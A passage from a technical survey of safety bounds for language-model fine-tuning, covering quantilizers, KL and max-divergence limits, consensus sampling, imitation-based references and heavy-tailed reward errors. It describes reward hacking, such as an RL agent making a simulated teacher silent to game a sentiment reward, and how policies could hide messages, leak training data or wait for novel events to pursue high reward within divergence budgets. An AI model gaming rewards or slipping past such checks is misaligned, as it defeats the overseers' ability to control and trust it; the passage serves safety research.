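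Under an f-quantilizer, no action is more than 1/f times as likely as under the base distribution, so the max-divergence is at most log(1/f). Expected harm of any kind is also at most 1/f times what it is under the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces the work, gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution.

Suppose the reference policy gives a plain response 90% of the time, a better one 9.9% and a harmful one 0.1%, and a faulty judge ranks the harmful response highest and the plain one lowest. The harmful and better responses make up the top tenth, so a 0.1-quantilizer gives the harmful response 1% of the time and the better one 99%. Its KL divergence from the reference is log 10, or 2.3. Another policy with the same KL divergence could give the harmful response 43% of the time.

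Quantilizing also achieves the highest expected reward possible under the cap. If no action can become more than ten times as likely, a quantilizer raises the best-ranked actions to their limits, in order, until no probability is left. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of a stated reward and an unstated part of what the designer wants. If the unstated part can only subtract from performance, and the demonstrators lose k to it on average, then a quantilizer loses at most k/f, which is 0.1 when k = 0.01 and f = 0.1. The guarantee fails if the unstated part has no upper limit.

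Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the stated reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, while the true goal was to stay up and move forward. Agents trained to maximize the stated rewards exploited them in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true goals. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a driving task and in video pinball.

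Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey approximated each quantilizer by training a network to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that imitation. A language-model quantilizer would have a similar weakness if a developer trained a new policy on the top tenth of the reference's responses instead of sampling from them directly.

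### Long responses and repeated prompts

A fixed mixing weight limits how much each token's probabilities change, given the two models' predictions, but it doesn't limit the total change over a response. In the "yes", "no" and "maybe" example, the mixture at w = 0.5 had a divergence from μ of 0.19 nats. If one token in ten had that much divergence and the rest had none, a 500-token response would have a total of about 9.4 nats. A KL divergence of that size would allow an event with a one-in-a-million chance under μ to happen more than 70% of the time.

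He and colleagues cap a whole response at a level that grows with its maximum length, and their smallest nonzero cap for 200 tokens was 100 nats. If the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of 1 in 30, the passage has a probability of exp(−680). A max-divergence of 100 nats would keep that passage essentially impossible, but with a KL divergence of 100 nats, a policy could recite it about 15% of the time.

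If each response has a max-divergence of at most one nat from the reference, the expected number of harmful responses is at most 2.7 times what the reference would produce on the same prompts, however many responses there are. But if a harm requires a particular combination of responses, the factors for each response multiply. Over ten turns, the combination could become e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely, so a one-in-a-million combination could reach 2.2%. Quantilizers have the same problem, because ten choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

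For any positive max-divergence budget, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* constructs a model that stays within that budget of pure random noise on every prompt, yet lets a user recover the entire training set with more than 99% probability. The number of prompts needed grows only polynomially with the size of the training set and the inverse of the budget.

Noise can leak information. Suppose the reference answers 0 or 1 with equal probability. With a budget of 0.1, a model can give the true value of a secret bit 55.3% of the time. If a user asks about 850 times, the majority answer is right about 99.9% of the time. To prevent this, a developer would have to cap the total budget across all of a user's prompts, and perhaps across users who work together.

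### Which properties the bounds can cover

A bound on output probabilities helps when the harm is a property of the text itself, the reference rarely produces that text in response to the same prompt, and the budget covers the whole stretch of text that contains the harm. Verbatim copying of a long passage fits these conditions well, because a model that wasn't trained on the passage would almost never produce it. Other harmful text that the reference rarely produces also fits, such as working instructions for a weapon that its training data didn't cover.

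Closeness to the reference guarantees less about refusal. If the reference fails to refuse a dangerous request one time in a thousand, a max-divergence of one nat keeps the failure rate below 0.3%, but a KL divergence of one nat allows it to reach 22%. Developers often report only the average divergence over many prompts, which can hide larger changes. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a policy could switch from nearly always refusing those prompts to always complying and add only 0.007 nats to the average.

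Honesty depends partly on facts outside the text. Suppose a reference policy truthfully replies "I don't know" to a question. A more capable policy might give the same reply even though it could answer correctly. The divergence between their output distributions would be zero, but the second policy's reply would mislead the user. A tight budget can also make answers less accurate, as it did in the earlier biography tests.

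The effects of a plan are hard to bound for a similar reason. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, and harm follows if it chooses a certain option at least 60 times. The reference chooses that option half the time, and the agent chooses it 60% of the time. Each choice adds only 0.02 nats of KL divergence, and no single choice looks unusual, but the chance of harm rises from 2.8% to 54%. A cap on the total KL divergence across all 100 decisions could limit this shift. It would not help if the reference's ordinary actions became harmful because of something in the situation that neither model had information about.

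### Consensus sampling

A program can avoid amplifying shared harms by not renormalizing. It draws one response from the arithmetic mixture, accepts it with the probability used in the earlier rejection sampler, and otherwise gives no answer. The chance of a harmful output is then at most π(A)^(1−w) · μ(A)^w, without the division by Z. In the example with two refusals, the program would give the harmful answer 10% of the time, a refusal 19% of the time and no answer 71% of the time.

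Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a method based on abstaining for any number of models. It is meant for harms that inspection can't reliably detect, such as a message hidden in an image or a security flaw planted in computer code. The developer assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which, and chooses a maximum number of rounds R. Each round works as follows:

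1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a response y.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to y.
3. Average the s lowest of these probabilities and divide by the average of all k. Accept y with the resulting probability.

If the program accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. For three models with s = 2, a response with a probability of 2% under each model is certain to pass, while one with probabilities of 0.001%, 0.001% and 6% passes about one time in 2,000.

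For any set of harmful outputs, the program's harm rate is at most R times the average rate of the s safest models. In one round, the chance of returning y is the average of all k models' probabilities for y times the acceptance probability. This product equals the average of the s lowest probabilities, so it can't exceed the average over any particular s models, including the safest ones. Summing over the harmful responses and over R rounds gives the bound. The argument works for every set of outputs, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

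The drawback is that the program may abstain. It does so with probability (1−V)^R, where V is the chance that a given round accepts a response and R is the number of rounds. Kalai and colleagues show that when most of the models are safe, V depends on the overlap between the safe ones. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the program abstains at most 0.9^R of the time. Twenty rounds would lower that limit to 12%, but the program's harm rate could then be up to 20 times the safe models' average.

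The example with two refusals shows that the guarantee limits how often the program gives a harmful answer overall, but not what share of its answers are harmful. With k = 2 and s = 1, the lower probabilities are 1% for each refusal and 10% for the harmful answer. In one round, the program gives the harmful answer 10% of the time, as either policy would. But it abstains 88% of the time, so 83% of the answers it does give are harmful. With five rounds, it gives the harmful answer 39% of the time.

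Low overlap is a serious obstacle for long text. The overlap can't exceed the normalizer of the geometric mixture, because the smaller of two numbers is never above their geometric mean. If Z_t is 0.95 at each of 500 tokens, the overlap is below one in 100 billion, and the program would almost always abstain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified outputs such as chemical formulas, and suggest training models to aim for a common distribution.

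The two experiments were small. In one, the program combined three sources of 64-bit strings, one of which hid a message. Longer messages were rarer under the two safe sources, so the program suppressed them more strongly. In the other, the image model Janus-Pro-7B produced pictures for 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary, while the third hid a made-up credit card number in each picture. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of the third source's pictures.

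| Method | Abstained | Returned a picture with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With 30 prompts, a true failure rate as high as 12% would be consistent with seeing no failures. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, while the third put all its probability on its own picture. Kalai and colleagues present it as a sanity check. Even under these conditions, the formula gives an abstention rate of 50% with one round.

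The method also depends on the models failing independently. To plant a hidden trigger that gets past it, an attacker would need to corrupt more than k−s models. But some jailbreaks work on many models at once, and Kalai and colleagues expect the method to help less against those. A current policy and its own earlier checkpoint probably share many failures, which would make them a weak pair. The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, and Kalai and colleagues say it doesn't cover societal harms or harms that arise from multiple interactions.

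### A variant that never abstains

In December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* criticized consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable when unsafe models coordinate. Unsafe models can make it reject safe responses by giving them very low probabilities. The paper's proposed variant, reliable consensus sampling, keeps the rejected responses. If all R rounds fail, it takes up to s responses with the highest acceptance probabilities and returns the one to which the k−s most confident models give the highest total probability.

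The guarantee is now that the harm rate is at most R times the safe models' average, plus (1−V)^R times the chance that the fallback returns something harmful. The added term shrinks as R grows, so the paper treats it as negligible, but it shrinks very slowly when the models barely overlap. If V is 0.001 and R is 65, the program uses the fallback 94% of the time, and the bound puts almost no limit on how often those responses are harmful. The original method would abstain in these same cases.

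The paper tested both methods over 8,000 repetitions, using probabilities from Qwen models for the safe models and altered versions of them for the unsafe ones. Its "safe rate" is the share of runs that ended with a response from a safe model, so abstentions count against the original method. The "unsafe" columns below give the remaining runs, which presumably ended with a response from an unsafe model.

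| Unsafe models | Original: safe | Original: abstained | Original: unsafe | Variant: safe | Variant: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Coordinating | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The variant gave many more answers from safe models, which the paper reports as a fivefold improvement. But it also returned answers from unsafe models about twice as often when those models were a minority or coordinated, and about 1.6 times as often when they were half of the group. When the original method answered under coordination, about nine in ten of its answers came from unsafe models, so the criticism of its robustness is partly justified. Which method is better depends on whether a missing answer does less harm than an unsafe one.

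## When the reference or the reward is wrong

The bounds in the previous section compare a model with its reference policy. They protect people only if the reference behaves like the trusted policy, and an optimizer with a faulty reward can still do damage within them. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the reference only imitates a trusted policy. Kwa and colleagues study rewards whose errors are occasionally enormous.

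### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Let ρ be the trusted policy, such as that of careful human demonstrators. Training a reference μ to imitate ρ makes KL(ρ‖μ) small, and a KL penalty on the trained policy π keeps KL(π‖μ) small. The developer wants KL(π‖ρ) to be small too, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the first two being small doesn't guarantee this.

Their proof uses only two outcomes. Suppose the demonstrators never take a forbidden action, while μ and π each take it 1% of the time. Then KL(π‖μ) is zero and KL(ρ‖μ) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, but KL(π‖ρ) is infinite. Replacing the 1% with a small enough positive probability brings KL(ρ‖μ) arbitrarily close to zero, and KL(π‖ρ) stays infinite.

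KL(π‖ρ) is infinite because the demonstrators never take the action. If they took it one time in a billion, KL(π‖ρ) would be only 0.15, although π would take it ten million times as often as they do. A geometric mixture of π and μ doesn't help in either case, because the two are identical here and every mixture of them is equal to π.

### Why new situations are the weak point

An imitator has the least evidence about its demonstrators in situations they never faced. Cohen and colleagues analyze an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could be producing the demonstrators' actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and the weights then change according to how well the programs predict. The argument runs as follows:

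1. Pick an event that has not yet happened and that a short program can recognize.
2. For each program the imitator considers, write a variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues high reward.
3. Let Δ be the number of extra bits this takes. The variant's starting weight is then at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
4. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
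5. When the event happens, the variants together still hold at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking strategy gives it.

The strategy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ · log 2, however safely the demonstrators behaved. If Δ were 20 bits, the limit would be 13.9 nats. A realistic Δ would probably be much larger, because the extra code must describe the reward, the event, a target level of reward and a search for a good strategy. But the agent incurs this divergence once, not at every action, and adds none while it imitates the reference and waits for a suitable event.

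Step 5 holds for every sequence of actions, so the same number is also an upper bound on the max-divergence. Using this stricter measure, which gave better protection against rare harms, therefore doesn't solve this problem.

More demonstrations help only by making the remaining new events harder to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching a round-numbered time step is a new event that takes very little code to recognize.

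The theorem shows that some high-reward strategy has a low KL divergence from the reference policy. This is dangerous only if an optimizer can find such a strategy and very high reward requires bad behavior, such as seizing control of the reward signal. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a neural network may rule out behavior to which this ideal imitator would still assign some probability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the failure of such a careful reasoner is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful.

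### The experiment with Mixtral

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in practice using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, scored how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

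Mixtral was also the reference policy. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each episode, either 10 or 20 nats. At each token, a small trained network adjusted Mixtral's logits and chose how much of the remaining budget to use. The program then formed an arithmetic mixture of the adjusted policy and Mixtral's own, weighted to give the chosen divergence. The team had first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but it either stopped constraining the agent after the agent found a high-reward strategy or prevented the agent from learning at all.

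The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. Mixtral then tended to leave the student's replies empty too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at about 0.5. The agent with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. The 10-nat budget was too small for that switch, and the agent using it established the silence less reliably. Both agents used most of their budget on the first few responses, after which Mixtral continued the pattern with little further use of the budget.

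GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first policy in each row.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral alone | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral alone | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length without raising the total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty responses stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A small average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a long conversation stays normal.

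The experiment supports part of the theory. A policy with a budget of 10 nats can, roughly speaking, turn something that happens in one conversation in 22,000 into its usual behavior. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so they infer, but did not measure, that the agent was further from real people than from Mixtral. Language models may also tend to continue repeated patterns, which would produce the same result without the kind of uncertainty in the theorem. The experiment also didn't test whether reward-maximizing strategies are generally simple. It covered only one task, with three 20-nat runs and four 10-nat runs, one of which the team discarded because the agent had learned too little.

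### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

| Model of the demonstrators | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
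|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | – |
| Second | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Third | 65% | 35% | 0% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 29.9% | 0% | 10.1% |

If the true model of the demonstrators is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least its divergence from the demonstrators, so a KL budget against the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrators. In this example, a policy with a finite budget could never take action C. The developer can make the chance of ever dropping the true model as small as they like, but a smaller chance means keeping more models and asking for help more often.

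Requests for help become rarer over time. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that the cubes of the help probabilities have a finite sum, so the imitator can't keep asking 10% of the time forever. But nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, though they are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. The method also needs people to be available, and it could stop a very capable agent from doing useful things that no demonstrator would do.

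### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the judge's error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Extreme values are rare under such a distribution, but a policy can produce them more often while keeping its KL divergence from the reference small.

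The construction sets a threshold t and multiplies the probability of every response with a reward above t by the same factor, so that together these responses have probability c/t for some constant c. For example, suppose rewards under the reference policy start at 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³, and so average 1.5. Let c = 10, so that the new policy produces rewards above t with probability 10/t.

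| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t under μ | Chance under the new policy | Average reward | KL from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

As t grows, the average reward stays about 15 points above the reference's while the divergence falls toward zero. Replacing 10/t with 1,000/t would raise the gain to about 1,500, and the divergence would still approach zero. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^−t of exceeding t, a gain of about 10 would still require a divergence of 9.9 nats at t = 1,000.

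The extra reward may not bring any extra value. If true value has a light tail, its average must approach the reference's as the KL divergence approaches zero. A policy can therefore get unlimited reward at vanishing divergence while being no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Raising the penalty strength τ doesn't help. When the reward has a heavy tail, the average of exp(r/τ) under μ is infinite for every τ, so the formula for the optimal policy has no finite normalizer.

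Light-tailed errors can be harmless. If the true value and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then the average true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues found a similar difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors when they replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts only responses above a reward threshold. This rule works like a quantilizer whose fraction shrinks as the threshold rises. With heavy-tailed errors, the accepted responses eventually had no more value than average ones.

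Whether the judge's errors are independent of response quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Suppose the errors are zero on average at every level of quality, but large for mediocre responses and absent for the best and worst. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses that the judge overrated. This may explain why reward models can fail under optimization even when their scores have light tails, as they did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

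El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, independently prove that the tail of the error determines whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of value and finds that heavy-tailed errors can then make optimization harmful where independent errors would only make it useless.

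### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

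They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one was so unlikely under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, where a tiny divergence gives a large gain.

These results are reassuring for two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also point out that other policies earn high reward too, so training might not find the ones they construct.

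More recent tests give some reason for concern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they also trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a 2025 reward model, by feeding it raw token numbers instead of readable text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. The attacked model's scores kept rising, while those from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Optimization can therefore produce extreme scores that would not show up in tests on ordinary responses, although this attack had much more direct access to the reward model than a chat model normally has.

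### Bounded and pessimistic rewards

If the reward is bounded, a KL penalty also caps the max-divergence from the reference. When every reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal policy, μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) divided by its normalizer, can't make any response more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as the reference does, so the max-divergence is at most 1/τ. The equilibrium of Nash-MD's penalized game has this property because win rates lie between 0 and 1. But at τ = 0.1 a response could still become about 22,000 times as likely, and at the τ of 0.008 in Munos and colleagues' experiments, the cap of 125 nats would rule out very little.

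*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses this kind of limit. Its method, PAR, replaces the raw score with the estimated probability that a person would prefer the response to a reference response, and the paper credits the bounded reward for PAR's stable training. But limits can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore very large gains and losses if its developer clipped its rewards.

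*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses. In its experiments, policies trained on the original reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while policies trained on the pessimistic reward model didn't need the penalty. If this holds more widely, a better reward model could make it less important to stay close to the reference policy.

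### What carries over to a fixed-weight mixture

Both sets of theorems are about optimizing reward under a KL penalty or budget. A geometric mixture with a fixed weight doesn't itself optimize reward, so the results apply to it only through the policy π that training produces.

Mixing in the reference after training strongly suppresses Kwa and colleagues' construction. In the table's second row, the policy π produces rewards above 1,000 with probability 1%, compared with one in a billion under the reference. At w = 0.5, the mixture produces them about three times in a million. Its average reward is 1.505, almost the same as the reference's 1.5 and far below π's 16.5.

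This protection can disappear if training rewards the mixture itself. To bring the mixture back to 1%, π would have to produce these extreme responses 99.999% of the time. The divergence of π from the reference would then be 20.7 nats, while the mixture's would still be only 0.15. This is the cancellation problem described earlier for Gan and Zhu's method, and a heavy-tailed reward strongly pushes training toward it.

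A mixture gives less protection against the strategies in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, because the reference gives them some probability. If π has learned such a strategy, the mixture gives each of the strategy's action sequences at least 2^(−wΔ) times the probability that π does. With Δ = 20 and w = 0.5, mixing could make the strategy at most about 1,000 times rarer.

Mixing at each token also loses most of its effect once a pattern has started, because the reference then gives the pattern a high probability too. Suppose π makes the teacher silent 99% of the time, while the reference makes it silent 1% of the time at first but 95% of the time after several silent turns. At w = 0.5, the mixture is silent 50% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time later.

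### Penalties that react more strongly to rare responses

Another option is to replace KL divergence with a measure that charges more for large increases in probability. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/μ(y) − 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/μ, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed table, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003, but chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to 100 million. A chi-squared limit also caps the increase in average reward at the reward's standard deviation under μ times the square root of χ².

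*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds this measure into DPO by changing one function in its loss. The paper proves that the resulting method, χPO, is never much worse than the reference and can compete with any policy that the training data covers well enough. Methods with only a KL penalty lack this guarantee because they can overfit to errors about responses that are rare in the data.

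Zhang and colleagues use Rényi divergence, a family of measures ranging from KL to max-divergence. The order-2 version is log(1 + χ²). They prove that bounding Rényi divergence also bounds the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a small reward model, raising the magnitude of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power to create extreme values without changing the ranking of responses. Scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, and Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so part of the benefit may come from a larger penalty.

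For agents that take many steps, what the penalty measures may matter more than which divergence it uses. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares penalties on an agent's actions in each situation with penalties on its occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions it encounters. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference's actions but moved patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. This is the same problem as in the earlier example of 100 small decisions.

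Their theorem assumes that the stated reward and the true one have a correlation of c under the reference. With gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ [stated gain − √((1−c²) · χ²)] / c,

where χ² compares occupancy measures. If c is 0.8, the stated gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The chat task used a larger reward model as the true reward. Each chat response was a single action, so the two kinds of penalty were the same.

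| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², actions | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 |
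| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | – | 16.94 | – |

Occupancy penalties beat action penalties in all four multi-step tasks. The gain from replacing KL with chi-squared was usually smaller, and in the chat task it was within the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which a developer couldn't do. However, they also found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths. They expect the difference between action and occupancy penalties to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

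### Faults and missing skills in the reference

Stricter penalties still treat the reference as the standard. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem limits how much worse a policy can be than the reference, and Huang and colleagues' guarantee has the same baseline. If the reference gives dangerously wrong medical advice 2% of the time, a policy can satisfy either guarantee and still give that advice. Even a perfect imitator would copy the demonstrators' mistakes, so Cohen and colleagues require only that people trust the demonstrators to avoid the particular outcomes at issue.

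A reference can also become outdated, so a weight that was harmless early in training can erase a skill later. Suppose training teaches π to give a correct proof 99% of the time, while the reference gives it one time in a million. The mixture gives the proof 94% of the time at w = 0.1, but only 1% of the time at w = 0.5.

A related problem is learning from the reference's own responses, which Huang and colleagues measure with a coverage coefficient equal to 1 + χ². A policy that always gave this proof would have a coefficient of one million. The number of comparisons needed to match a policy grows with its coefficient, so data sampled from the reference would provide almost no guidance about the proof. Stricter penalties make this worse because they discourage large increases in probability whether the response shows a new skill or a new fault.

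### When each new model becomes the next reference

Updating the reference lets the model keep its new skills, but it also adds any new faults to the reference. Even if each update is small, many updates can add up to a large change. For example, a fault that occurs one time in a million under the original reference can become common after enough generations, though each generation has a KL divergence of at most 0.01 from the one before.

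| Generation | Highest possible rate of the fault |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 8.7% |

The divergences of the five steps add up to 0.05 nats, but the last model's divergence from the original is 0.91 nats. A single update of 0.05 nats could have raised the fault's rate to at most about 0.6%. The 0.91 figure assumes the worst case, in which every update favors the same fault, but a judge that consistently overrates something would push in that direction. Keeping the original model and measuring every generation against it would show the total divergence.

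Ackermann and colleagues investigated why resets had improved the summarizer described earlier. If resets only weakened the KL penalty, as the ideal case suggests, lowering the penalty strength should have worked equally well, but no strength matched the results with resets. After the reward leveled off in each round, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Their explanation is that long training between resets moves the policy toward regions where small parameter changes barely affect the reward, and that the reward model tends to be more reliable there.

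They therefore penalized large gradients directly and dropped the KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, an instruction-following dataset, a three-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 59.2% with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with none of these. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the training preferences and judged the results. In the earlier mathematics test with a language model as judge, the gradient penalty raised the larger model's true accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 55.5% for the KL penalty.

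These results suggest that developers can reduce some reward hacking without staying close to a reference. But the supporting theory assumes continuous actions and a smoothly varying true reward, neither of which fits text well. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that if the judge overrates a broad region of similar responses, a small gradient would be misleading and the method could favor a wrong answer.
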